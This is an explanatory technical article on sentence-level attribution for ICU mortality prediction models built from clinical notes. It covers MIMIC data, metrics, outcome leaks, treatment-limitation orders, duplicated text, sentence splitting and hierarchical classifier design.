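# Explaining ICU mortality predictions from clinical notes: sentence-level attribution and its use in audit

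## Predicting death in intensive care from clinical notes, and what a sentence score claims

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Most survive. *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 101,196 patients in 20 American ICUs, of whom 10.4% died before leaving the hospital. Throughout a stay, nurses, physicians, radiologists and therapists write notes about the patient. A mortality prediction model takes those notes as input, often alongside vital signs and laboratory results, and estimates the probability that the patient will die in hospital. Sentence attribution divides that estimate among the sentences of the notes, giving each a number for how much it raised or lowered the estimate.

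### The task, and the scores hospitals already use

For every prediction, the model receives only the notes staff wrote before a cut-off time, usually 24 or 48 hours after admission. The outcome is death at any later point in the stay, so a death in the third week still counts. The phrase "48-hour in-hospital mortality", common in this field, is easy to misread because the 48 hours refer to the length of the record given to the model.

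Hsu, Karnwal and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, considered the 24-hour version both the hardest and the most useful. Recent work often uses 48 hours, including *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) and *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Both studies leave out ICU stays shorter than 48 hours. The exclusion matters because 14.7% of the deaths that Marafino and colleagues recorded came within the first 24 hours, and a 48-hour model can't learn from those patients or help them.

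Hospitals already estimate the risk of death with severity scores. The best known are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score). As Liberski, Czajka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*, APACHE II and SAPS II each assign points for 12 physiological measurements, such as blood pressure and white cell count, and add points for age and certain chronic illnesses. A formula or table then converts the total into a probability. For example, an APACHE II total of 20 to 24 corresponds to a 40% risk of death for a medical patient and 30% for a surgical one.

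Managers use these scores mainly to compare units. *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems* (Moralez, Amado and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit where 35% of patients died in a year and the scores predicted 30%. The standardised mortality ratio is 0.35/0.30, or 1.17, which means 17% more deaths than expected.

Severity scores do not use the notes. When they were designed, a trained nurse had to extract the data by hand, which took about 30 minutes per patient for APACHE, so the designers had good reason to keep the list of inputs short. As a result, Marafino and colleagues point out, a brief jump in heart rate counts the same as a sustained arrhythmia. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* argues that clinicians predict which ICU patients will die reasonably well, so their notes should contain some of that judgement. Marafino's team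 measured a clear gain from adding text, but Hsu and colleagues, who started from 767 types of structured measurement, found almost none.

Researchers also disagree about how to use the estimate. Bakumenko and colleagues imagine a ranked list on the ICU dashboard after the first 48 hours, with a threshold that prompts a nurse or rapid-response team to review the patient, and possibly an earlier conversation about the goals of care. Moralez and colleagues advise against using severity scores to guide goals of care because the scores describe populations. Liberski and colleagues accept that a high score may open that conversation but say it cannot by itself justify withholding treatment. Even if the probabilities are perfectly accurate, about one in ten patients with a predicted mortality of 90% will survive, and the score cannot identify which one. This remains true when the model also uses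 the clinical notes. The question is mostly hypothetical for now, since Liberski's team found little evidence that hospitals routinely use ICU models of this kind.

### MIMIC-III and its notes

Most of the research uses one public database, MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). It contains records of more than 40,000 patients who stayed in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012, with names removed and dates shifted (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database*). Researchers anywhere can obtain it after completing a course on research with human participants and signing a data use agreement. PhysioNet (2026), the site that distributes it, warned in June of significant delays in reviewing applications.

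The notes table has 2,083,180 rows. Hsu and colleagues removed patients under 18, records without an admission number and other unusable entries, which left about 1.2 million notes. Each note has a category, which is its document type. Note lengths are in tokens, the words and punctuation marks that software splits text into.

| Note category | Average length (tokens) | Admissions with at least one | Number of notes |
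|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 241 | 73.0% | 506,528 |
| Radiology | 449 | 83.3% | 338,834 |
| ECG | 43 | 61.3% | 123,042 |
| Physician | 1,369 | 18.2% | 92,426 |
| Discharge summary | 2,195 | 96.7% | 47,572 |
| Echo (heart ultrasound) | 464 | 45.8% | 34,064 |
| Respiratory | 205 | 8.1% | 32,798 |
| Nutrition | 602 | 6.4% | 7,971 |
| General | 290 | 6.4% | 7,710 |
| Rehab services | 622 | 4.6% | 5,321 |
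| Social work | 446 | 2.8% | 2,294 |
| Case management | 260 | 1.3% | 939 |
| Pharmacy | 512 | 0.1% | 97 |
| Consult | 1,206 | 0.1% | 78 |

Fewer than one admission in five has physician notes, but those notes are long. They make up about 8% of all notes and an estimated 23% of the text (note count times average length), whereas ECG reports make up 10% of the notes and 1% of the text. The category that matters most can therefore depend on whether importance is measured per note, per sentence or per patient.

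The notes for an admission average 11,135 tokens, with a median of 6,437; a minority of very long records raises the average. Both figures cover the whole admission, including the discharge summary, which Hsu's team withheld from the mortality model because it may reveal the outcome. The text available at 24 or 48 hours is therefore shorter.

MIMIC-IV, the successor database, lacks most of these categories. According to the MIMIC documentation, its notes module has only discharge summaries and radiology reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, count 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, and no nursing or physician notes. The main database has since reached version 3.1, which PhysioNet still listed in November 2026, but Yang and colleagues, writing in August, paired that version with the 2023 release of the notes.

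This seriously restricts new studies. Comparing nursing sentences with physician sentences requires either MIMIC-III, whose newest notes are from 2012, or a hospital's own records. Studies that use MIMIC-IV have to compromise. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) relies on radiology reports alone and lists the missing nursing and physician notes as a limitation. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses three sections of the discharge summary (chief complaint, medication on admission and past medical history) and makes its prediction at the time of discharge. The paper acknowledges that this design does not establish how well the model would perform early in a stay.

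### Measuring the predictions

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged patients who died, and recall, the share of patients who died that the model flagged, across all alarm thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the death rate, so about 0.10 in an ICU where one patient in ten dies. This makes AUPRC more sensitive than AUROC when deaths are rare. When Marafino and colleagues added the full course of each vital sign and laboratory value to their model, and then words from the notes, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.899 to 0.922, while AUPRC more than doubled, from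 0.265 to 0.434 to 0.545.

Both measures depend only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would change neither measure, but the predictions would be wrong as probabilities because the model would no longer be calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk die. Liberski and colleagues observe that studies of ICU models rarely report calibration, although it is what matters when a doctor quotes a figure to a family.

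The last quantity is a scale. The log-odds of a probability p is

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above. Many classifiers add up evidence on this scale and convert to a probability only at the end. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends on where the patient started. A patient at 10% goes to 23%, one at 50% goes to 73%, and one at 90% goes to 96%. A sentence score is therefore hard to interpret unless whoever reports it states the scale.

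### What a sentence attribution states

The model of Bakumenko and colleagues shows the additive idea in its plainest form. One component estimates risk from vital signs, another from notes, and a final step combines them:

log-odds of death = b + w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the standardised log-odds from the vital signs and from the notes, w₁ and w₂ are weights learned from data, and b is a constant. Because the formula is a sum, the notes contribute exactly w₂ × z₂ to a patient's score. The notes component itself is a large neural network that processes all the text together, so it has no separate term for each sentence. Every method for calculating a sentence's contribution compares the real input with some other input.

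With occlusion, the simplest method, that other input is the same set of notes minus one sentence:

score of sentence s = F(all notes) − F(all notes except s)

where F is the model's output, on a stated scale. Other methods compare with an empty record or an average one. The choice can change the answer. If two notes both mention septic shock, deleting one mention may barely move the risk, while a comparison with an empty record may credit both. Bakumenko and colleagues state their comparison input for the vital signs, a sequence of zeros that stands for no measurements at all. They also compute those attributions on the probability scale, while the split between vital signs and notes is in log-odds, so nobody should add the two sets of numbers together.

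A complete sentence attribution reads something like this: the sentence "pupils fixed" raised this model's log-odds of death for this patient by 0.8, compared with the same notes without it. This is a claim about software, but readers easily mistake it for one of three other claims, none of which follows from it.

A sentence's attribution score does not show that the sentence is true. MIMIC's *The noteevents table* warns that staff fill in heart ultrasound reports from templates, and that a single report may contain both "Mild PA systolic hypertension" and "Severe PA systolic hypertension" (PA is the pulmonary artery) because someone forgot to delete a line. An attribution method will score both statements, although they cannot both be right. The same table has a column for notes that a physician has marked as errors, which a model will process like any others unless its builders filter them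 out.

A sentence that raises the predicted risk does not necessarily describe a cause of death. Yang and colleagues removed a patient's notes one at a time and recorded the change in predicted risk. A note reporting impaired responsiveness and another reporting severe low blood sugar both raised the risk, but the patient survived, so neither condition caused a death. Scores that point towards survival are no safer to read causally. In the model of Marafino and colleagues, one of the terms associated with survival was "EBL", for estimated blood loss. Losing blood does not protect patients, but surgeons record it after operations, so the term marks a surgical patient.

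The third is that a doctor would find the sentence important. The literature calls this plausibility, the degree to which an explanation seems reasonable to a human reader, and distinguishes it from faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model actually used. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) gives an example in which the two differ. Kamalov took a model that predicts dementia from several tests, hid some of the results and had software fill the gaps with substitute values. The attributions still gave the hidden tests 12% to 23% of the total credit, depending on how the gaps were filled. An explanation that cites a brain scan as a reason for high risk would seem sensible to most neurologists, even when the scan was hidden and the model had only a substitute value.

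A clinician's approval of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful to the model. A clinician's puzzlement is not evidence against faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of Marafino's model has to list blood loss among the terms that lower the predicted risk of death.

### Two kinds of audit

"Audit" has two meanings in a hospital, and sentence scores bear on them very differently. A model audit is a systematic check of a prediction model's behavior against stated criteria, such as whether its probabilities are calibrated or whether it depends on text it should not have. A clinical audit is a systematic review of patients' care against explicit standards, done to improve that care. One example is checking whether patients with sepsis got antibiotics within the time the standard allows.

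Suppose the highest-scoring sentence in a patient's record is "family agrees to comfort measures only", meaning that staff will treat symptoms and no longer try to prolong life. If the score is faithful, it gives an audit direct evidence that the model's high estimate rests partly on a decision staff made because they already expected death. The model's apparent foresight therefore comes partly from their judgment. Liberski and colleagues note that up to 80% of deaths after cardiac arrest follow the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, so a pessimistic prognosis can also help bring about the death that seems to confirm it.

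In a clinical audit, the same score does little more than direct a reviewer to a page of the record. Whether the decision was right depends on the patient's condition and wishes and on what the standard of care required that day, none of which the score measures.

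## Preparing the notes: time limits, outcome leaks, repeated text and sentence boundaries

A sentence such as "family agrees to comfort measures only" can get a score only if it is still in the text when the model runs. Before then, researchers decide which notes are early enough to include, which ones reveal the outcome, whether to keep repeated sentences, and where each sentence starts and ends. These decisions differ between studies of the same MIMIC-III notes, so the explanations could differ even if the models were identical. The decisions are sometimes described in a few lines of an appendix.

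### Fixing the prediction time

A model that predicts at hour 48 should receive only the notes a doctor could have opened by then. MIMIC-III has three relevant time fields. The chart date gives only the day, the chart time gives the hour and minute when staff charted the note, and the store time gives when they saved it.

Chart times are approximate because nurses used to write observations on paper in hourly blocks. According to MIMIC's guide, nurses often still record a measurement taken at 04:23 under 04:00, and may not validate it until 04:40.

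A gap between a note's chart time and its store time can leak later information into a prediction. Suppose the cutoff is hour 48, and a nurse charts a note at hour 47 but saves it at hour 50. A filter on chart time keeps the note, although it was not in the record at hour 48 and may describe something that happened at hour 49. Filtering on store time solves this for nursing and physician notes. It doesn't work for radiology, ECG or echo reports, which never have a store time, according to the MIMIC documentation. ECG and echo reports have no chart time either, only a date.

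Bakumenko and colleagues dropped every note without a chart time, which must have removed all the ECG and echo (heart ultrasound) reports. Explanations of their model therefore can't include sentences from echo reports, but this is a result of the filter and isn't evidence that ultrasounds don't matter.

Hashir and Sawhney (2019), in *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes*, kept these reports and gave each one a chart time of midnight (00:00) on its chart date. If the window closes at 10:00, an echo report written at 15:00 that day is treated as written at 00:00 and included in the input. Using the end of the day would be safer because it would exclude every report written after the window closes, although it would also exclude some written before then.

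The same study took a precaution worth copying by leaving out patients who died within 72 hours of entering the ICU. Even with a 48-hour window, at least a day should then separate the last note from any death. The drawback is that the model isn't trained on patients who die on the third day.

Even a correct timestamp gives the time of the note, which may be later than the time of the observation. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on narrative text in critical care, points out that text an algorithm reads at 16:00 may reflect an assessment from 09:00. An explanation should show the note's time beside each sentence, and the reader should treat it as the latest time the observation was likely made.

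### Removing outcome leaks

An outcome leak is text that shows a model the outcome it is supposed to predict, or a decision that staff made because they expected the patient to die. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) gives an extreme example. A model with all the data up to the moment of death could learn the accurate but useless rule that a patient whose ventilator was turned off in the last hour will die.

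Three papers that use MIMIC-III have different rules for preventing outcome leaks. *Three-level Hierarchical Transformer Networks for Long-sequence and Multiple Clinical Documents Classification* (Si and Roberts, 2021) excludes discharge summaries, which state whether the patient died. *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data* (Husmann, Yèche and colleagues, 2022) withholds the last note. *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text* (Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz, 2020) uses only notes written during the ICU stay.

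| Study | What the rule removes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Si and Roberts | Discharge summaries; notes charted after death or discharge | Notes from the final hours, including any that record the withdrawal of treatment |
| Husmann and colleagues | The last note | An earlier note that records the same decision |
| Feng and colleagues | Notes from outside the ICU stay; discharge summaries; notes written after the outcome | ICU notes from the final hours |

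Si and Roberts report no 24- or 48-hour limit for mortality, and their model reached an AUROC of 0.968. The text-only model of Husmann and colleagues, which predicts at 48 hours, reached 0.779. Leaks may explain some of the difference, but the models and patients differ too, and Feng and colleagues, who also report no fixed limit, got only 0.78. A high AUROC is a reason to look for leaks but doesn't prove there are any. The more certain problem is that a model given notes from the last hour of life performs a different task from one whose notes stop at 48 hours, and its top-ranked sentences may come from a stage when nobody needed a prediction.

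Husmann's team excluded the last note because it might mention the death directly. This makes sense for another of their tasks, an hourly prediction of death within the next 24 hours, where the notes can run close to the time of death. There is less reason to do it for a prediction at hour 48, because if the time filter works, the patient was still alive when every remaining note was written. The rule then mainly removes the most recent description of the patient, so explanations can only draw on older text. The team accepts that the rule may lower performance and names keyword filtering as a more thorough alternative.

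Feng's team did filter by keyword for a second task, predicting sepsis. They deleted every sentence that contained "sepsis" or "septic". A keyword list for mortality would need more care, because "expired" means "died" in a nursing note and "breathed out" in a ventilator reading, so someone has to read a sample of the sentences it matches.

Inputs other than the text can also leak the outcome. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects an earlier version of a 48-hour mortality model that used the total length of the ICU stay as an input, which is unknown until the patient leaves. A notes model could repeat this mistake by recording each note's position as a fraction of all the notes in the stay.

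Time filters also miss leaks from plans that staff write down before the outcome happens. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on an easier outcome, whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. For the patients who did, the team used only notes from the day of the operation, but the model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc". The team then masked the influential planning words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became better calibrated, but it found fewer of the patients who went home the next day. Cho's team warns that a model may infer a masked word from its surroundings, so masking reduces a leak but may not remove it.

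In the ICU, the equivalent of "dc tomorrow" is "family meeting at 3 pm re goals of care". The note has a legitimate timestamp and the patient is still alive, but it shows the likely decision about the patient's care.

### Deciding about treatment-limitation orders

Treatment-limitation orders are the hardest case. A do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order means staff will not attempt to restart the heart if it stops, a do-not-intubate order rules out a breathing tube, and comfort measures only goes further than either. Many of these orders come long before the end of a stay. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) nevertheless treats a 48-hour window as safe from leaks, on the grounds that comfort-care orders and withdrawal of treatment tend to come near the end.

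*Influence of resuscitation status on the performance of APACHE III, APACHE IV* studied 2,596 ICU patients, of whom 252 had a DNR order by the end of their first ICU day. These patients included 32.5% of those who later died in hospital and 6.9% of those who survived. Those percentages imply that about 37% of patients with an early order died, compared with about 8% of the rest. An early order is therefore a strong marker of risk, although most patients who had one survived to leave the hospital.

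Orders from any point in the stay are a much stronger marker. At a hospital in Riyadh, *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* found that 67.8% of patients with an order died in the ICU, against 8.5% of those without. Timing probably explains part of the difference between the two hospitals, though they also differ in many other ways. An order on the first day may record a wish the patient has held for years, while one in the last hours may be written because staff and family have given up hope of recovery.

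Do-not-resuscitate orders are in the chart at prediction time and affect the outcome, which is a reason to keep them. A patient with such an order will not be resuscitated if their heart stops, so a model without this information will tend to underestimate the risk of death. The argument for removing the orders is that, like the comfort-measures sentence, they reflect the ward staff's own forecast, which the model then repeats to them.

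Orders also depend on more than how ill the patient is now. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* followed 10,157 patients who were on life support and initially had no limits on resuscitation. Of these, 1,669 later received DNR orders and 770 moved to comfort care, and the rate of such limits was 37% higher for each additional decade of age. If a model's score also influences the orders, its forecast can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

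An invented example shows how including or removing DNR orders changes the risk estimate. Suppose 100 patients have similar notes, except that 20 have a DNR order. Of those 20, 12 die, and of the other 80, 8 die. A well-calibrated model given the orders would estimate a risk of 60% for the first group and 10% for the second. Without the orders, it would estimate (12 + 8)/100, or 20%, for everyone.

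The 60% is the risk given the patient's condition and the limits on treatment, and the 20% is an average over patients with and without limits. Neither model estimates the risk that patients with limits would have faced with full treatment, because the orders still affected who died, even when they are deleted from the input.

The sentence scores also change. In the first model, removing the DNR sentence lowers a patient's predicted risk of death from 60% to 10%, a score of 2.6 in log-odds, provided no other sentence reveals the order. In the second model, the DNR sentence has no score, and sentences that often accompany an order, such as "chaplain visited", may score higher. Because other text can indicate a DNR order, it is difficult to remove all traces of one. If a filter deletes "DNR" but leaves "full code" (no limits on resuscitation) in other patients' notes, the absence of "full code"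 still suggests a DNR order.

Removing DNR orders from the notes may reduce overall accuracy only slightly. In the 2,596-patient study, adding DNR status to APACHE III raised the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.876, which was not a statistically significant difference. Perhaps the physiological measurements already captured most of the predictive information in the order. But APACHE III is a severity score, and the input to a notes model also includes the conversations around the order.

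*Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) suggests broadening the outcome instead to include contact with palliative care and transfer to it, as well as death. The notes then have to stop before the first of these events, and the model no longer estimates the risk of death alone.

Whether to remove orders to limit treatment from the notes depends on how the model will be used. Removal is better for a list that prompts staff to review patients, since staff already know about the orders. It is also better for comparing units, because otherwise every order raises a unit's expected deaths, and a unit that limits treatment readily will look good. The orders belong in the model when it is used to tell a family what is likely under the current plan. An auditor can train both versions and report both estimates for each patient. A large gap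 between the two shows that the patient's estimate depends heavily on the order.

### Handling copied text

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) reports the largest available count of duplicated text, covering 104 million notes from one American health system. A word counted as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that test, 50.1% of words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Slightly under half of the duplicated text came from a different author. The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher.

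*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) measured copying in a single ICU, using software that logs where each character of a note came from. Copied text made up 42% of trainee doctors' progress notes in 2017 and 56% in 2022. When the team checked the copied passages in 173 notes against test results, orders and drug records, 149 of the notes had at least one error. In one example, a doctor had copied "No new imaging" from a note two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the last 24 hours. A model will process that sentence as new information. MIMIC-III's notes are older than any of these, and their rate of copying may be quite different.

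Feng's team handled repetition by deleting any sentence that had already appeared in an earlier note. This shortens the text, but it also affects the explanations. Credit for a finding always goes to the first note that contains it, even if a later author checked the finding and chose to repeat it. The model also can't distinguish a problem that lasted an hour from one that lasted two days, because a repeated sentence such as "remains on norepinephrine" (a drug that raises blood pressure) is kept only once.

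Feng's team also removed digits, and the order of the steps matters. Removing digits before duplicates turns "creatinine 1.2" and "creatinine 4.8" into the same sentence, so the second, which shows the kidneys failing, is deleted as a duplicate.

Exact matching doesn't catch a fact restated in other words. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can find omissions in notes that AI drafted from recorded consultations. Of the 1,791 facts they checked, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place in the same note. These were corrected reference notes, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI-written notes and an even rougher guide to ICU notes. They also tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of the results. The panel rejected most of the others because the fact was still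 there somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Keeping repeated text and labeling it is safer than deleting it. Each sentence gets a list of the other notes that contain it, and the explanation displays the list. Repetition can also affect the attribution scores, because copies can mask each other's contribution or split it between them. *From Sentiment to Signal* goes further and recommends that a system give heavily duplicated notes less weight or decline to produce a result, and report how often it declines.

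### Splitting the text into sentences

Most sentence splitters look for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. In clinical notes, the full stop also marks abbreviations, so these splitters find sentence endings that aren't there (Kreuzthaler and Schulz, 2015, *Detection of sentence boundaries and abbreviations in clinical narratives*). They also miss real endings, because many sentences have no final punctuation. Xu, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic sentence segmentation of clinical record narratives in real-world data*, marked the sentences in 90 MIMIC-III notes by hand, counting headings and list items as sentences, and found that only 39% ended in sentence-ending punctuation.

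Here is a short invented note ("d/w" means "discussed with"):

```
Resp: intubated. No evidence of
pneumothorax. Seen by Dr. Lee, plan d/w family
Meds:
- norepinephrine
- vancomycin
Code status: DNR
Lactate   06:00  2.1   12:00  4.8
```

| Part of the note | Split at every full stop and line break | Line breaks removed, then split at punctuation | Split by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | "No evidence of" / "pneumothorax" | "No evidence of pneumothorax." | "No evidence of pneumothorax." |
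| Doctor's visit | "Seen by Dr" / "Lee, plan d/w family" | One sentence that runs from "Seen by" to "4.8" | "Seen by Dr. Lee, plan d/w family" |
| Drug list | "Meds:" / "norepinephrine" / "vancomycin" | Part of the same sentence | "Meds: norepinephrine" / "Meds: vancomycin" |
| Code status | "Code status: DNR" | Part of the same sentence | "Code status: DNR" |
| Lactate table | "Lactate 06:00 2" / "1 12:00 4" / "8" | Part of the same sentence | The whole row |

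The first method harms explanations the most. If "pneumothorax" is split from its negation, gets a high score and appears alone on the screen, the reader will think the patient had a collapsed lung when the note rules it out. The model may have picked up the negation from the neighbouring fragment, but the reader of a highlighted list won't see that fragment. Si and Roberts split at full stops and line breaks and call the result "highly sub-optimal".

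With the second method, the DNR order, two drugs and a rising lactate share one score, so a reader can't tell which of them produced it. *Med-gte-hybrid* (2025) prepared notes in roughly this way, removing line breaks and then using the standard splitter from the NLTK library. It also dropped fragments of fewer than five words. Some of the most serious statements in an ICU record are that short. The rule would delete "Resp: intubated" from the invented note and could delete "pupils fixed" from a real one.

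Xu's team compared seven widely used splitters with one they trained on clinical notes. A sentence counted as correct only if its first and last characters matched the hand-marked version. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a tool's sentences that are correct with the share of the true sentences it finds. For the last column, they removed tables and other non-sentence text before scoring and tidied the other tools' output.

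| Splitter | F1 on raw notes | F1 after clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 17 | 48 |
| cTAKES (made for clinical text) | 22 | 27 |
| NLTK | 39 | 71 |
| Stanza | 40 | 72 |
| Trankit | 52 | 60 |
| Xu and colleagues | 88 | 88 |

The clean-up column suggests that much of the standard tools' trouble comes from layout problems that a few rules can partly fix. The new splitter scored 88, close to the 89 that two human annotators scored against each other before they settled their disagreements. But the test covered only 18 notes, from the same hospital as the training notes, so another hospital should run its own check. Xu and colleagues timed one round of annotation, which took under six minutes a note. At that rate, a sample of 20 would take about two hours.

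Their comparison did not include large language models. *CNSight* (2025) tested these models on a related task, dividing notes into sections, and found that they did best overall on its sentence-level tests, with GPT-5 the most consistent. Anyone who uses one to split sentences should confirm that it returns the original characters, because if it changes the wording, the scored sentence no longer matches the record.

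### What to record at each step

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Prediction time | The cut-off; which time field decided for each note category; the treatment of notes without a time; notes dropped, by category; the shortest gap between the cut-off and a death |
| Outcome leaks | The rule and any keyword list; how many notes and sentences it removed; a sample of the deleted text and of the text just before the cut-off |
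| Treatment-limitation orders | Kept, removed or both; the phrases searched for, including "full code"; the share of patients with an order before the cut-off, and death rates with and without one |
| Copied text | The matching rule; whether digits were still present when it ran; the share of text it matched, by category; which copy stayed; where the other copies are |
| Sentence boundaries | The splitter and its version; any minimum length; the treatment of headings, lists and tables; its F1 on a hand-marked local sample; each sentence's start and end position in the original note |

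## Building a classifier that reads words, sentences and notes in turn

A hierarchical classifier preserves sentence boundaries, which are lost if a model runs all the words together. It turns the words of each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), combines the sentence vectors into one vector for the note or the patient, and calculates the risk of death from that vector.

Researchers built models this way partly because patient documents are long. BERT, the pretrained language model behind much of the work on clinical text, accepts at most 512 tokens, and 2,842 of the 5,147 patient documents that Feng and colleagues prepared were longer. Length matters less now that newer models accept 8,192 tokens. The other reason is explanation, because a model with one vector per sentence can easily give each sentence a score. Whether that score reflects the sentence's effect on the prediction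 depends on what the later layers do with the vectors.

### From words to a risk estimate

This example uses an invented record with three sentences: "Pupils fixed", "Family at bedside" and "No effusion" (no fluid around the lungs). Real models use vectors of dozens or hundreds of numbers, but vectors of two numbers are enough to show the steps.

The model starts with a vector for each word. Suppose "pupils" is (0.2, 0.6) and "fixed" is (1.0, 0.2). An attention layer gives each word a weight, with the weights in a sentence adding up to 1, and the sentence vector is the weighted average. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, then

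s₁ = 0.25 × (0.2, 0.6) + 0.75 × (1.0, 0.2) = (0.8, 0.3)

Suppose the same step gives s₂ = (0.1, 0.2) for the family's visit and s₃ = (0.1, 0.9) for the absent effusion. A second attention layer weights the sentences, here at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the patient vector is again a weighted average:

p = Σ aᵢsᵢ = 0.6 s₁ + 0.1 s₂ + 0.3 s₃ = (0.52, 0.47)

The last layer has a learned weight for each entry of p, written w, and a constant b. The product w · p means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

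log-odds of death = b + w · p = b + Σ aᵢ (w · sᵢ)

With w = (4, −2) and b = −2, the log-odds come to −0.86, a risk of 30%. The right-hand side of the formula has one term per sentence:

| Sentence | Attention weight aᵢ | w · sᵢ | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils fixed | 0.6 | 2.6 | +1.56 |
| Family at bedside | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| No effusion | 0.3 | −1.4 | −0.42 |

Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a sentence raises or lowers the estimated risk. A display that highlights sentences by weight alone would rank "No effusion" second, and a reader looking for reasons behind a high risk would mistake it for one, although it lowers the estimate. Multiplying each weight by w · sᵢ gives a score whose sign shows the direction of the effect.

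Even the signed terms differ from occlusion scores. If "Pupils fixed" is removed from the record, the other two weights rise to 0.25 and 0.75 so that they still add up to 1, and the log-odds fall to −3.05. The occlusion score is therefore 2.19, compared with a term of 1.56. Both numbers are correct, but the occlusion score also includes the effect of reweighting the other two sentences.

This division also relies on each sentence vector containing only its own sentence. Most published models break that condition somewhere, usually to predict better.

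### Two levels of convolution, and a prediction from every sentence

In *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction*, Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) built both levels from convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a sequence. Each word-level filter covers three, four or five neighbouring words, calculates a number at every position in the sentence and passes on only the largest. A filter can therefore respond to a phrase such as "no sign of pneumothorax" as a unit. With 50 filters of each width, a sentence becomes 150 numbers. The model adds 10 more to represent the note's category, and it learns a separate set of 10 for each of the 14 categories in MIMIC-III. A second set of 50 filters then slides over the sentences, three at a time, and each passes on only its largest value, so the patient is represented by 50 numbers.

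Each of the 50 numbers comes from one window of three sentences, so at most 150 sentences determine the prediction, and a small change to any other sentence would have no effect. Because of the category vector, the word "unchanged" can affect the prediction differently in a radiology report and a nursing note. A sentence's score therefore depends on both its words and its category, so anyone who tests the model by moving a sentence to another note has to keep the category fixed.

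The basic version of this model performed poorly, so the team made every sentence predict the outcome as well, a technique called target replication. For one patient, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = l(r, y) + (λ/n) × Σ l(rᵢ, y)

Here r is the patient's predicted risk, rᵢ is the risk predicted from sentence i alone, n is the number of sentences and y is the outcome. The function l is the cross-entropy, which is −ln r if the patient died and −ln(1 − r) if the patient survived, and λ is the weight on the sentence predictions. The extra term gives the word-level filters direct feedback. Without it, feedback would reach them only through the sentence level and its maximum over the whole record. For death within 30 days of discharge, the AUROC was 0.682 without the term and 0.858 with it.

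The sentence predictions can also be used to rank sentences. For one patient in the task of predicting death within a year of discharge, the sentences most suggestive of death described brain metastases, and those most suggestive of survival included "no effusion". But rᵢ is the risk a sentence suggests on its own. The model computes its final prediction from the sentence vectors without using rᵢ, so rᵢ doesn't measure how much the sentence contributed to that prediction.

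Grnarova and colleagues admit that some neutral sentences rank too high as evidence of death or survival, and the loss helps explain why. Suppose a patient died, the model predicted a risk of 0.8, and the record has two sentences: "Pupils fixed" with rᵢ = 0.9 and "Turned every two hours" with rᵢ = 0.2. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.22 + ½ × (0.11 + 1.61) = 1.08, and about three quarters of it comes from the sentence about turning. Training will raise that sentence's predicted risk, although nurses also turn patients who survive. Over thousands of patients, the increases and decreases in a common sentence's predicted risk should roughly balance, but a rarer sentence may happen to appear mostly in the records of patients who died.

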